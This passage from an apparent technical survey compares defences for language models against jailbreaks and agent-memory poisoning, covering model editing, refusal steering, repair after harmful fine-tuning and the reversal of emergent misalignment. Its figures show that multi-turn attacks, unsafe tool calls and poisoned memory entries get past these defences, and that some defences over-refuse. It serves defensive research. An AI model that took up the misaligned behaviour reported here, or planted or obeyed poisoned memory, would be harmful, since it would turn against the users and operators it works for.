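| AutoDAN | 100% → 11.2% | 26.5% → 0% |
| GPTFuzzer, which varies hand-written jailbreaks | 100% → 13.4% | 23.5% → 0.9% |
| DeepInception, which uses fictional scenes | 100% → 13.1% | 8.7% → 0.9% |
| MT-Bench score (conversation quality) | 7.26 → 7.08 | 6.55 → 6.48 |

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, later retested LED and found a larger loss of general ability. LED lowered Llama-2's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.80 and Vicuna's from 6.77 to 3.70. They were promoting a rival method. They also ran LED with its default settings, so careful tuning might have reduced the loss.

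### Does the chosen layer cause the behaviour?

The two methods differ in where they edit. DINM selected layer 29 of Llama-2's 32 layers in 1,147 of 1,350 test cases, and always selected the last layer of Mistral. Yet when Zhao and colleagues edited only layer 26 of Mistral, the PAIR attack still succeeded 78.4% of the time. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted parts of safety-trained models and located refusal around layers 8–11, but it covered only two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

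Part of the disagreement comes from what each method measures. DINM selects the layer where two answers differ most. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so differences may accumulate towards the end of the model whatever the texts are about. LED selects layers whose removal stops the model from refusing. Some early layers also help the model process the request, so removing them may stop a refusal only because the model can no longer process the request properly.

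A more direct test is to edit a different layer. With DINM on Mistral, the average share of safe answers was 96.6% when editing the chosen layer 32, 77.6% for layer 31, 76.7% for layer 15 and 67.9% for layer 1. With the added sentence and no edit, it was 71.6%, so the choice of layer clearly matters. But layer 32 is the last layer and has the most direct effect on the model's words, so it may be a convenient place to change an answer even if the harmful behaviour arises earlier.

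LED's results are less specific to the layers it selected. Editing only layer 4, one of the selected safety layers, reduced PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 85.0% to 12.3%, but editing only layer 13, which was not selected, also reduced it to 19.0%. Research on editing facts gives another reason for caution about using localisation to choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested causal tracing, which locates a fact by restoring parts of a disrupted computation until the right answer returns. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in the edit's success.

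Wang and colleagues also suggest that DINM partly erases the source of harmful answers, while conventional training only bypasses it. They found that DINM left the activations entering the edited matrix unchanged and reduced the matrix's "toxicity", as measured by a probe, by 2.72%. The activations could not have changed, because DINM edits nothing before that matrix. The drop in toxicity is small for such a large effect on behaviour, and Wang and colleagues call their explanation hypothetical.

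### One failure or a whole class?

DINM's results suggest that a single edit can protect a model against categories of harm the edit did not target. After an edit on one category, such as insults, Llama-2 resisted more than 70% of attacks in every other category, and Mistral more than 95%. All these attacks had worked on the unedited models.

A model that refuses everything would also pass this test. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a measure of how similar a model's answers to harmless requests are before and after the edit, with 100 as the best score. It compares DINM with single-layer fine-tuning and with the paper's own method, ToxEdit.

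| Model and method | Edited attack stopped | Other attacks stopped | Similarity on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 14.8% | 33.0% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, single-layer fine-tuning | 82.2% | 90.6% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DINM | 82.9% | 99.4% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ToxEdit | 97.8% | 98.6% | 95.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, unedited | 8.4% | 20.6% | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, single-layer fine-tuning | 81.6% | 19.8% | 95.4 |
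| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DINM | 81.3% | 74.0% | 66.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ToxEdit | 91.6% | 98.0% | 94.6 |

Single-layer fine-tuning on Mistral fixed only the case it was trained on. DINM on Llama 3 stopped nearly every attack but ruined the model's answers to harmless questions. When a user asked what to cook for a sick girlfriend, the edited model apologised over and over. DINM seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, without correcting a particular mistake.

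ToxEdit avoids this by keeping both the original matrix and an edited copy. A small classifier uses the activations to detect prompts that look harmful, and only those go through the copy. Without the classifier, ToxEdit's similarity score on Llama 3 fell to 6.7, so the method relies on it to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When the classifier was trained on examples from other collections, ToxEdit still stopped nearly all attacks, but the similarity score was only about 65.

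Some answers counted as safe are repetitive text rather than refusals. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, edited six models with DINM and found that Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the word "car" again and again. A safety classifier labels such text safe because it contains nothing harmful. The learning rate in this test was 50 times the rate Wang and colleagues used for Mistral, which probably made the damage worse. But at lower rates, repetition still increased as unsafe answers became rarer. Only Qwen2-7B stayed fluent after DINM.

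Most edits made in English also failed to protect the models in other languages, though Qwen2-7B was again the main exception. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) is one attempt to solve this by changing only a few weights.

Editing the mail assistant has the same problem as unlearning. An edit that taught it to refuse a stranger's order to delete messages could easily make it refuse the same order from an employee. Repetition would also be a problem, because an agent that keeps repeating text can't produce a valid tool call.

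### EVA: calculating the new weights

EVA, from May 2026, returns to the idea of editing by subject. It extends *DELMAN* (2025), which linked harmful words to safe responses in text-only models, to models that also read images. GPT-4o picks out the word that carries the harmful intent, such as "hack", and EVA averages the activations for that word across several sentences. It then searches for an output of the feed-forward block that would lead to a refusal. A formula adapted from MEMIT gives the new weights:

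W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V − W K

K contains the activations for the harmful words, V contains the outputs that lead to refusals, and R is the gap between V and what the current weights W produce. C summarises activations from Wikipedia text and keeps the change to W small in the directions that ordinary text uses most.

The attack figures in the table are averages over Greedy Coordinate Gradient, AutoDAN and PAIR on four sets of harmful requests.

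| Model | Attacks on unedited model | Same attacks after EVA | Attacks regenerated against EVA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 → 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 → 8.48 |

SafeEdit's jailbreak templates are fixed, while the EVA tests also include attacks on the edited model itself. However, the researchers ran the same attack programs with the same settings, so none of the attacks was designed to exploit EVA's reliance on particular words. MT-Bench tests ordinary conversation, so it can't measure how often the edited models refuse a harmless request that contains an alarming word.

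With images, the side effects depend heavily on which part of the image the edit uses. EVA reports that editing a model using a randomly chosen part of each image stopped every attack but lowered the model's general score from 56.9 to 10.4. Using the part most closely linked to the harmful word also stopped every attack, and the score fell only to 55.5.

### Many edits in succession

A developer who patches each new jailbreak will eventually make many edits to the same model. SafeEdit doesn't test this, because it evaluates each edit separately. Dong and colleagues applied ten DINM edits one after another and tested the model on all ten cases after each edit. Failures, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers, fell steadily only for Llama-2. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 became severely repetitive, and Ministral gave more unsafe answers as the edits interfered with one another. Even Qwen2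 got worse after more than eight edits. The test used only one order of edits, but a dependable method should work in any order.

Research on editing facts has tested much longer sequences of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. The model's general ability stayed stable in the early rounds, deteriorated rapidly after the tenth and then collapsed almost completely. A developer who checked the model after 500 edits might therefore have seen no warning. EVA's formula comes from MEMIT, so a long series of safety patches could carry a similar risk.

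This damage can be avoided. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared editors over 10,000 factual edits. Those that took earlier edits into account did better but could still deteriorate after thousands of edits. Editors designed to match the result of making all the edits in one batch preserved general language understanding through all 10,000. But facts are narrower than refusals, so it is uncertain whether 10,000 safety edits would be equally harmless.

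### Who can edit a model

Editing requires access to the weights, so a company that builds its mail assistant on a commercial model through the provider's interface has to leave any edit to the provider. With an open model, the company can edit the weights itself. EVA took 0.4 hours on one graphics processor to edit Vicuna, and the edited model needs no extra computation to answer. But anyone can still download the unedited model, so the edit protects only the copies that the company runs.

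## Refusal-boundary control: adjusting what a model declines

Edits to a model often made it refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Refusal-boundary control is meant to stop attacks without this side effect. The refusal boundary is the division in a model's activations between requests it answers and those it declines. Some methods retrain the model to sharpen this division, while others leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations as the model runs.

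Researchers often describe the boundary with a refusal direction. They collect activations from requests that the model refused and from requests that it answered, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(h | refused) − mean(h | answered)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, usually for the last token of the request. A new request's "refusal score", a term from *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), is higher the further its activations extend along *r*. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding *r* to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests, as *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. However, a single direction does not explain refusal in every model. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues added *r* to the activations of five open models at the strength that normally separates harmful requests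 from harmless ones. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse harmless requests, but Mistral-7B and Gemma 3 27B did not.

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. People wrote the requests in the XSTest and OKTest benchmarks, and automatic methods generated those in OR-Bench and PHTest.

### Circuit breakers

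Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the unlearning method RMU. Instead of pushing the activations for harmful text towards a random target, a circuit breaker turns them at right angles to their original direction, so that the later layers cannot continue the harmful answer. Training minimises

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(M(x), M₀(x))) + c₂ · ‖M(z) − M₀(z)‖

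where *x* is a harmful example and *z* is one whose activations should stay the same. M and M₀ are the activations of the model in training and of the original model. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the first term stops pushing. As training proceeds, c₁ shrinks and c₂ grows.

Some of the harmful examples contain the answer without the request, because a safety-trained model would refuse the request and never produce the activations that the training is supposed to disrupt.

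On Llama-3-8B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which used attacks absent from training. The MT-Bench conversation score hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. But the refusal rate for harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the training data as examples of behaviour to preserve, so it would have been too easy a test of over-refusal for this model.

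They claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the same model with Crescendo, an attack that unfolds over several messages, and it succeeded 54.2% of the time. That figure is approximate because an automatic judge scored the attempts and did not always agree with the researchers, but it is far above the 3.8%.

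One remedy is to train circuit breakers on harmful conversations with several turns. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The success rate of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, fell from 63.0% against circuit breakers trained only on single messages to 15.5%. However, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.7% to 34.0% on OR-Bench and from 14.7% to 43.7% on PHTest.

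Lu and colleagues explain this by looking at the activations. Harmless requests on sensitive subjects produce activations close to those of harmful ones, and the circuit-breaker loss does nothing to separate the two. Training that disrupts the harmful activations therefore disrupts some of the harmless ones too.

### X-Boundary: separate, disrupt and hold in place

X-Boundary adds a term that separates the two kinds of activations. Its training data includes 500 borderline requests, which are harmless but sound dangerous, with helpful answers written by GPT-4o. The loss has three parts:

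L_erase = mean of max(0, cos(M(x), M₀(x))) over harmful requests and answers *x*

L_retain = mean of ‖M(z) − M₀(z)‖ over examples *z* to preserve

L_separate = mean of max(0, cos(M(y), M₀(b))) over pairs of a refusal *y* and a borderline example *b*

L = c₁ · L_erase + c₂ · L_retain + c₃ · L_separate

The first term is the one used in circuit breakers. The second keeps the activations of ordinary conversations, borderline examples and refusals close to their original values. The third, which is new, moves the activations of refusals away from those of borderline examples. This indirectly moves harmful requests away as well, because most harmful activations end up near those of refusals once training has disrupted them.

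The table compares X-Boundary on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers that Lu and colleagues had also trained on multi-turn attacks.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| RedQueen succeeds | 25.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Crescendo succeeds | 34.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
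| Harmless requests refused, OKTest | 9.0% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |
| MMLU score | 68.3% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

X-Boundary is about as secure as circuit breakers but refuses far fewer harmless requests, averaging 14.8% across the four tests, compared with 34.8%. The original model refused 9.4%, so X-Boundary still adds some unnecessary refusals, and it more than doubled refusals on PHTest. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were 4.8% for the original model, 47.8% for circuit breakers and 7.8% for X-Boundary.

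Some of these tests resemble the training data. The borderline requests came from the same source as OR-Bench, although Lu and colleagues removed any that overlapped with the test. The harmful conversations came from the team that created ActorAttack. The other three over-refusal tests are therefore better evidence for the separation term. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the term reduced refusals on those three tests by an average of 9.75 points more than the borderline examples alone did.

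X-Boundary was less effective on models that reason step by step before answering. On a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 34.0%, while circuit breakers reduced it only to 77.5%.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Steering adds the refusal direction to the activations while the model runs. If it does so for every request, it causes severe over-refusal. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore added a condition. Their method, CAST, compares the activations with a second direction, *c*, which represents harmful requests. In simplified form, the rule is

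h′ = h + λr if |h·c| ÷ (‖h‖ ‖c‖) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

where λ sets the strength of the steering and θ is the threshold. Suppose that a model had only two activations, that *c* is (1, 0) and *r* is (0, 1), and that λ is 3. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the second number reaches 4.

| Invented request | h | Similarity to *c* | Result at θ = 0.7 | Result at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
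| Openly harmful | (4, 1) | 0.97 | Refused | Refused |
| Request for a recipe | (1, 2) | 0.45 | Answered | Answered |
| Question about a drug's dangers | (3, 2) | 0.83 | Refused | Answered |
| Disguised harmful request | (3.5, 2) | 0.87 | Refused | Answered |

At the lower threshold, steering changes the openly harmful request from (4, 1) to (4, 4), so the model refuses it. Steering without a condition would change the recipe request to (1, 5), and the model would refuse that too. Choosing θ is difficult because, in the last two rows, the lower threshold blocks a legitimate question and the higher one lets an attack through. A threshold of 0.85 would separate these four requests, but other requests might need a different one.

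In real models, a search program chooses the layer, the threshold and whether steering starts above or below that threshold. CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3% on Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with little tendency to refuse. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%, but the harmless requests were ordinary instructions that did not particularly resemble harmful ones.

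CAST failed badly in later tests on other subjects. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with CAST scored zero on two sets of maths problems because CAST misclassified the problems as harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4% with CAST. Both teams were promoting rival methods. A developer might avoid this failure by including maths problems when choosing the threshold, but nobody can list every subject that users will bring up.

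AlphaSteer avoids a fixed threshold. It adds λΔh to the activations, where Δ is a matrix that meets two conditions as closely as possible:

Δh ≈ 0 for harmless requests, and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones

To build the matrix, Sheng and colleagues first find the directions in which harmless activations are close to zero. They restrict Δ to those directions, so it has almost no effect on harmless requests, and then fit it to turn harmful activations into *r*. They tested the matrix against seven jailbreak methods.

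| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks stopped | XSTest questions answered | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Steering every request | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

AlphaSteer clearly does best in these tests, but it still relies on examples of harmless requests to determine what it should not change. Such comparisons also depend on how researchers set up the competing methods. Circuit breakers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 96% to 17% in these tests, but only from 80.7% to 80.4% in tests by Lu and colleagues.

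ALTSTEER, a method proposed by Kwon and colleagues, is designed mainly to add a safe alternative to a refusal. It steers a request if the model's activations point towards refusal on average across all layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, 95.9% of the requests this trigger selected were harmful, but it missed 23.5% of the harmful ones. Because the trigger depends on the model already leaning towards refusal, it is unlikely to catch an attack that the model misclassifies as harmless. The model answered 93.6% of XSTest questions with or without ALTSTEER, and its refusal rates stayed about the same or fell slightly.

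As with model editing, a company can add steering only to a model it runs itself. Anyone who has the weights can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Does any of this repair a model?

Jing and colleagues list X-Boundary as repair, together with two methods that change only the input. Defensive Prompt Patch adds text to the prompt, and ECSO (Eyes Closed, Safety On) turns images into text. These two methods fit better under hardening, because they would leave any damage from harmful fine-tuning in the weights, and the unsafe behaviour could return as soon as someone removed the added step. ECSO also appears to depend on the model's ability to refuse harmful text, which harmful fine-tuning can destroy.

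Conditional steering also leaves the weights unchanged, but results on Hermes 2 Pro suggest it can compensate for weak refusals if the model still recognises harm. X-Boundary changes the weights, but Lu and colleagues applied it to intact models, so their results do not show whether it could restore one that an attacker had damaged.

### Drift over a long session

Bullwinkel and colleagues also examined why multi-turn attacks get past circuit breakers. They trained a classifier on activations from single-message conversations, and it separated harmful from harmless answers with 99.9% accuracy. They then applied it to the final, harmful answers from five successful attacks and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model could read. As they included more turns, the classifier marked a smaller share of the same answer's tokens as harmful.

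Putting the whole earlier conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the content of the history seems to matter more than the markers that separate the turns. This is a concern for agents because their context grows as they work, and a refusal boundary that works for a short request may be in the wrong place an hour into a session.

### From refusing in words to refusing to act

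A model can also refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each harmful request to five models, once as plain chat and twice with tools. In the ordinary tool setting, 10% to 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it rarely used tools, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

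The wording differed slightly between the chat and tool versions, so tools may not explain the whole gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Making tools available while asking for an answer in words reduced refusals by 6.4 to 38.9 percentage points in eight models. When the researchers also told the models to act, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points from the chat level. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 94.1% to 9.6%.

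The models' activations still showed that the requests were harmful, but when the models had tools, a request had to appear considerably more harmful before they refused. A mail assistant might therefore decline to explain how to destroy evidence but delete the evidence when an employee asked it to. As with safety classifiers, even a perfectly placed boundary would not stop a request that only named three messages from March.

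Steering does not easily close this gap. In four of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, activations along the refusal direction were weaker when tools were available. Restoring them to their chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. Steering strong enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the model's output.

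Training on tool calls may work better. Zou and colleagues added examples of harmful and harmless calls to the circuit-breaker data for Llama-3-8B. In a test that forced the model to begin its reply with a tool call, its compliance with harmful requests fell by more than 80%, and its score on a general test of tool use held steady. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports less consistent results from training models to refuse in text. In a small pilot, this training also stopped harmful searches in three combinations of model and training method, without affecting the harmless searches tested. But with the same method, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the search tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B kept repeating the tokens for a tool call.

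## Recovery after bad fine-tuning or poisoned memory

Most tests of unlearning, model editing and refusal-boundary control start with an intact model, so they can't show whether a method repairs damage. Jing and colleagues describe recovery from persistent compromise as an open problem for research on the user-agent boundary. Fewer studies start with a damaged system. In some, fine-tuning has weakened the model's safety training. In others, the model is sound but the agent's memory contains false records.

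### Pruning a model after harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) tested four defences that try to prevent this before or during fine-tuning. All four weakened when the fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes through the data, which some tasks need. The paper's own method therefore repairs the model after fine-tuning, whatever settings were used.

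It does so by pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. Antidote first runs harmful questions and answers through the damaged model and gives each weight *j* a score:

score = |wⱼ| × average of ‖Xⱼ‖

Here wⱼ is the weight and Xⱼ is the activation it multiplies. A high score means the weight has a large effect when the model processes harmful text. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, which takes about two and a half minutes and requires no further training.

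In the main test, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of short texts. A fifth of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. A classifier flagged 79.4% of the damaged model's answers to new harmful requests as harmful, and pruning reduced this to 64.6%. The same fine-tuning with clean data produced 52.3% harmful answers, so Antidote repaired slightly more than half of the damage. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Pruning a quarter of the weights reduced harmful answers to 57.0%, but also reduced accuracy to 80.1%.

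The harmful examples used for scoring matter less than the method's rationale suggests. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights with harmless text, the harmful share averaged 68.5%, compared with 67.4% with harmful examples. Pruning influential weights of any kind probably accounts for most of the effect. The main experiments don't test whether the harmful behaviour returns after more fine-tuning.

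### Adding safety back as a weight difference

Another remedy treats safety as a quantity that can be added to the weights. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced this method, called RESTA:

θ_repaired = θ_damaged + α · (θ_safe − θ_unsafe)

θ_safe and θ_unsafe are the weights of one model with and without safety training, and α sets how much of the difference to add. A developer without an unsafe version can make one by fine-tuning the safe model on harmful answers, as *SafeMERGE* (2025) did to reproduce the method. *LSSF* (2026) also starts this way, but adds only a compressed part of the difference.

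A single weight correction may not repair every damaged model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested repairs on adapters, small sets of added weights that hold what a model learned in fine-tuning. Before repair, attacks succeeded 54.1% of the time on average across eight subject areas, and two earlier repair methods reduced this only to 46.8% and 43.6%. The weight changes needed to restore safety in different subjects pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. The paper's method, NeWTral, calculates a separate correction for each adapter. It closed 87.8% of the gap between an adapter trained only on its subject and one also trained on safety examples. Adapters repaired this way scored 87.4 on knowledge, compared with 88.2 for the safety-trained adapter.

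### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour on subjects far from those in its training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

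The OpenAI team then tried to reverse the damage with a small amount of good data. They started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

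Recovery was less complete on a wider set of misbehaviours. All became rarer, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on good health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject therefore seems to suppress the general misbehaviour but leave more of the original fault than secure code does.

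Steering a model's activations can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues found a feature, a direction in the activations, that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models and brought misalignment close to its original rate. Like the steering used for refusals, this method leaves the damaged weights unchanged.

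Later work found that retraining can hide a fault without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. With the largest amount, 0.1% of the model's answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.41% when a system prompt required answers to be formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure coding examples. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on this test.

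A rate of 0.41% is still low, about ten answers in 2,400. Mixing good and bad examples in one training run hid far more misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on data that was 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt, and almost never without it. Retraining afterwards seems to remove most of the misalignment, but a developer can confirm this only by testing with prompts that resemble the bad data, which requires knowing what that data was.

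### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

A simpler remedy is to replace the damaged model with a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights from before the bad training. That copy was never trained on the bad examples, so they cannot have affected it. But the developer also loses everything useful that the model learned after the checkpoint was saved.

The Antidote experiments allow a rough estimate of this trade-off, although they did not test rollback. In one run on school maths problems, the learning rate was so low that fine-tuning barely changed the model, so the resulting model is a fair stand-in for the earlier checkpoint.

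| Llama-2-7B, maths problems | Harmful answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged by fine-tuning | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned with 20% harmful data | 77.8% | 21.9% |
| Fine-tuned, then repaired with Antidote | 65.3% | 16.1% |

Antidote restored half of the lost safety and kept about two-thirds of the new skill. Rollback would restore all of the lost safety but erase the new skill. The first row also shows that the initial safety training was weak, so even a perfect repair would have left a model that answered half of the harmful requests.

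A developer can recover the skill by restoring the checkpoint and repeating the fine-tuning without the harmful examples. In the sentiment test, this gave 52.3% harmful answers and 95.9% accuracy, both better than Antidote's results. The fine-tuning took 47 minutes on one graphics processor. However, the developer has to remove nearly all the harmful examples. When they made up 5% of the data instead of 20%, 76.7% of answers were still harmful. If the developer can't find the harmful examples reliably, a repair such as Antidote remains useful after the second round of training.

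Rollback is impossible if nobody kept a clean copy or knows when the bad data entered. As with model editing, customers of a commercial model have to leave rollback to the provider, and a developer can't recall damaged weights it has already published. Rollback is wasteful when a long and expensive training run went wrong only near the end. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples then requires far less training than repeating the run, but it may leave the kind of hidden fault that Dubiński and colleagues found.

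### A false record outside the model

An agent's long-term memory is usually a database outside the model. When a request arrives, software finds the stored entries that most resemble it and adds them to the text that the model reads. Pruning, unlearning with RMU or editing with DINM changes how the model processes that text, but a false entry stays in the database and the software keeps retrieving it. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint or switching to another model does not remove the entry either. If a false entry in the mail assistant's memory records that staff want the bank's messages deleted, even a sound model may take this for a genuine preference.

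The benchmark *MemPoison* (July 2026) begins to fill the gap that Chu found in tests of lasting attacks. Across ten agents without defences, poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's target. After a sanitising filter cleaned the memory, 27% of answers still shifted.

A poisoned memory entry often looks harmless by itself. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note to always prioritise urgent-looking emails, which is sensible until a phishing email arrives. The paper cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

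A-MemGuard compares memory entries when the agent retrieves them. It has the model reason about the request separately with each entry, and flags any entry that leads to different reasoning from the majority. The agent answers without the flagged entries. A-MemGuard also stores the faulty reasoning in a second memory, and the agent checks future plans against it. The flagged entries stay in the main memory, so this is closer to quarantine than to removal.

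Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival method, later found much less consistent results in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*. With GPT-5.4-mini, A-MemGuard reduced attack success from 60% to 7% on general questions, but only from 100% to 65% on one set of medical records. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard's majority check fails when an attack adds enough consistent false entries to become the consensus.

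*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), another recent defence, checks entries before the agent stores them. A poisoned entry has to resemble users' requests, or the software won't retrieve it, so MEMSAD rejects a new entry if its similarity to recent requests is well above what is normal for harmless entries. In combination with other defences, it caught every poisoned entry from three known attacks with no false alarms, but entries reworded with synonyms got past it. MEMSAD checks only new entries, so a developer who discovers poison already in the memory needs another method.

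### Finding and deleting the poisoned entries

MemAudit comes closest to a test of real clean-up, because it begins after an agent has already misbehaved. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, collect the harmful actions and replay each one several times, leaving out a different retrieved entry each time. An entry's influence is

influence = harm with the entry − harm without it

where harm is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. MemAudit also checks whether an entry contradicts others on similar subjects. It combines the two measures, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and deletes the entries with the highest totals.

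| Attack success rate | Before | After random deletion | After MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0% |
| Online shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 77.7% | 0% |

The comparison with random deletion of the same number of entries shows that MemAudit found the right ones. However, the attack success rates of zero may be optimistic. Tan and colleagues tried four weightings, and on GPT-4o's questions the two nearest to 0.6 left success rates of 34% and 29%. They also tested the cleaned memory on the same tasks they had used to find the poison. They don't report how many good entries MemAudit deleted, although the fall in attack success on questions means the agent was again answering those questions correctly.

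MemAudit fails abruptly as the share of poisoned memory grows. On GPT-4o's questions, it stopped every attack when 20% of the memory was poisoned, but when 25% was poisoned, 60% of attacks succeeded. The replay step helps explain this. Suppose two notes tell the mail assistant to delete the bank's messages. If MemAudit leaves out either one, the other still causes the deletion, so both get an influence of zero. The false entries in a large group also agree with one another, which makes the contradictions less noticeable.

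Liu and colleagues' own method, DREAM, reduces the weight of suspicious entries instead of deleting them, so a mistake need not be permanent. It adds slight random noise to the numbers representing each entry, looks for entries that react unusually, and over repeated rounds makes the software less likely to retrieve them. On the medical records where A-MemGuard left 65%, DREAM left 2.1%, and accuracy on harmless tasks rose from 70.8% to 85.0%.

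It is less clear why DREAM works. Its suspicion score is the sum of three measures, and Liu and colleagues tested it with some of them removed. Two of the measures each stopped nearly all attacks when used alone, but let 77% through when combined without the third. The third is calculated entirely from one of those two, so it adds no independent evidence. These erratic results suggest that the method may need careful adjustment for each new memory.

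### Rolling back a memory

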